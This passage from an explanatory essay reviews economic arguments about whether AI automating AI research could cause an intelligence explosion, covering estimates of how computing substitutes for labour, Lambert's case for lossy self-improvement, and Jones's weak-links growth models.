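If σ is below 1, extra labour can raise research effort only up to a limit. Software on fixed hardware could then keep accelerating only if β were negative. A negative β would mean that a fixed number of human researchers would also have produced acceleration, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. If σ is above 1, acceleration requires λ to be larger than β, which is the condition Ord uses. If σ is exactly 1, the condition is the same except that λ is multiplied by the weight of labour in research.

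Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how companies' purchases changed with prices. Computing has become much cheaper relative to wages, so if it can easily replace labour, companies should have used much more of it per employee. They used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In the first version of the analysis, each 1 percent fall in the relative price of computing was associated with about 2.6 percent more computing per employee, which gives a σ of 2.58.

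But the companies may have bought the extra computing because each experiment had become larger. An experiment that was informative for a small model may reveal little about one a thousand times larger. In the second version, Whitfill and Wu therefore count how many experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest model. The estimate of σ falls to −0.10. In theory σ can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers achieves nothing unless they can also run more large experiments.

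The two results support opposite conclusions, and the data are too poor to show which is right. The companies don't publish how much computing they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of the computing used for training, a ratio they took from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's development computing that year went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs, which would make research computing nine times training computing rather than a third of it.

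A changing ratio would bias the results, but one that was equally wrong in every year would not. A constant ratio also implies that the number of possible large experiments never changed, so the second estimate depends only on how staff numbers moved with prices once the size of training runs is held constant. Its close statistical fit is partly automatic, because training computation appears on both sides of the equation.

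The first estimate is also less stable than Whitfill and Wu suggest. They describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar, but one that calculates the price of computing differently gives a σ of 0.89. Their theory implies that computing blocks a software explosion when σ is below 1, though the margin of error for this check includes 1. The second version gives a σ near or below zero in every check.

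In the second version, new chips would relieve the bottleneck and reopen gains only if a company let its models grow more slowly than its research computing. If it doubles both its research computing and the size of its largest model, it can run no more full-size experiments than before.

Researchers could also get better at predicting large-scale results from small experiments. Whitfill and Wu treat this skill as constant, but if AI improved it, the same hardware would support more useful tests. It is unclear how far this can go, because some methods look worse than their rivals at small scale but better at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing and compare their progress. Using AI agents as the labour would make this experiment cheaper.

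### Lossy self-improvement

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects AI to become central to AI development without setting off an explosion. In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects, he argues that an explosion requires a loop that is closed, produces larger gains each time and loses no efficiency. He expects friction to prevent all three conditions from holding, and progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

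"Linear" could describe two of the four outcomes. A straight line on Epoch's index means steady exponential growth in effective compute, while a straight line on a measure such as tasks completed per hour means slowing percentage growth with no ceiling. Either would contradict self-sustaining acceleration, but exponential growth would still bring enormous gains.

Lambert's first reason is that AI improves things measured by a single score, such as a model's error on a test, while good researchers have to balance many aims. A lower error doesn't always make a model more useful. He estimates that over 90 percent of the challenge in the later stages of training is getting the last 1 to 3 percent of performance, especially if the model must not get worse at other tasks.

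Cunningham and colleagues include a similar possibility in their model. They separate the narrow abilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones that are useful in the rest of the economy, so progress in algorithms could accelerate while progress in broad abilities did not. Lambert goes further and doubts that better scores make AI much better at research itself.

Evidence on how well AI models can do research is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues report that in companies' own tests, models beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on optimisation problems, but often failed at complex debugging. Anthropic also compared its models' research decisions with those of its human researchers. Mythos Preview made the better decision 64 percent of the time in April 2026, while Claude models from 2025 did so half the time. This suggests that judgement is improving too, though choosing well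 at single decision points is easier than planning a whole line of research.

Lambert's second reason is that each additional agent tends to help less. He writes that a researcher gains a lot from directing three or four agents, but few people can find useful work for 30 or 40, and fewer still for 300. Copies of one model also tend to propose similar ideas, so the thousandth copy adds less than the first. AI could direct the other agents instead, but he expects it to run into the same difficulty.

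*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) argues that models that simply add up AI workers imply that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model. The paper therefore separates efficiency, the amount of research that AI produces per unit of computing on tasks it can already do, from capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all. Reducing the computing each AI worker needs raises only efficiency. A feedback loop that mainly improved efficiency could produce a huge supply of labour that can do only a fixed set of tasks.

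Lambert's argument about numbers is convincing for one generation of models, but it doesn't settle what happens when the next generation can do more kinds of work. He replies that agents will speed up known kinds of improvement without finding the new approaches that make further kinds possible. He draws a comparison with the hopes for AutoML, an earlier effort to automate model design, which never changed his own work as a researcher. But he acknowledges that language models have already gone much further than AutoML, so the comparison is a weak guide.

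His third reason is that people will keep deciding which projects get billions of dollars' worth of computing. He considers this a small source of friction.

### Weak links

The economist Charles Jones, whose 1995 model supplied the growth equation for a single loop, applies a similar argument to the whole economy. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he calls tasks weak links if a shortage of any one of them limits total output. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert. Growth accelerates only after machines do the vast majority of such tasks.

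The mathematics is the same as in Whitfill and Wu's model with σ below 1, but with many tasks in place of labour and computing. Suppose all tasks are equally important, σ is 0.5, and workers stay in their old jobs. Most of the gain then comes from automating the last few tasks. If machines do half of the tasks in unlimited amounts, output only doubles. If they do 90 percent, it becomes ten times as large, and if they do 99 percent, a hundred times.

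*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) finds a similar pattern in the past. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, 87 percent of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened, even if the machines already in use had kept improving. Better machines brought diminishing gains on a fixed set of tasks, and using them for new tasks restored growth. The data are rough, though, because Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to identify which tasks industries had automated, a step they call heroic.

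In one economic model, automation produces new ideas, which lead to more automation. If AI follows past patterns, growth accelerates for at least fifty years but reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, incomes in the model become infinite around 2060. The same feedback produces very different outcomes, depending mainly on how fast machines take over the remaining tasks.

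Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) notes that Jones expects AI to keep improving very quickly. He disagrees with more optimistic writers about how much the rest of the economy will hold AI back. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) also traces most of the dispute to weak links. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), on the blog Bayesian Investor, predicts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, because its author expects machines to take over tasks much earlier than Jones and Tonetti do. Their fastest scenario reaches 13 percent.

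Jones and Tonetti's dates don't apply directly to AI research, which involves far fewer kinds of work than a whole economy and little physical labour. Software progress could accelerate for a time while economic growth stayed modest. But economic output still limits spending on chips. Suppose spending on AI computing starts at 1 percent of world output and doubles every year, while output grows by 2.5 percent a year. After six years, AI computing would take 55 percent of world output. Long before that, growth in spending would have to slow to roughly the growth rate of the economy, and most further growth in computing would have to come from chips that provide more computing for the same money.
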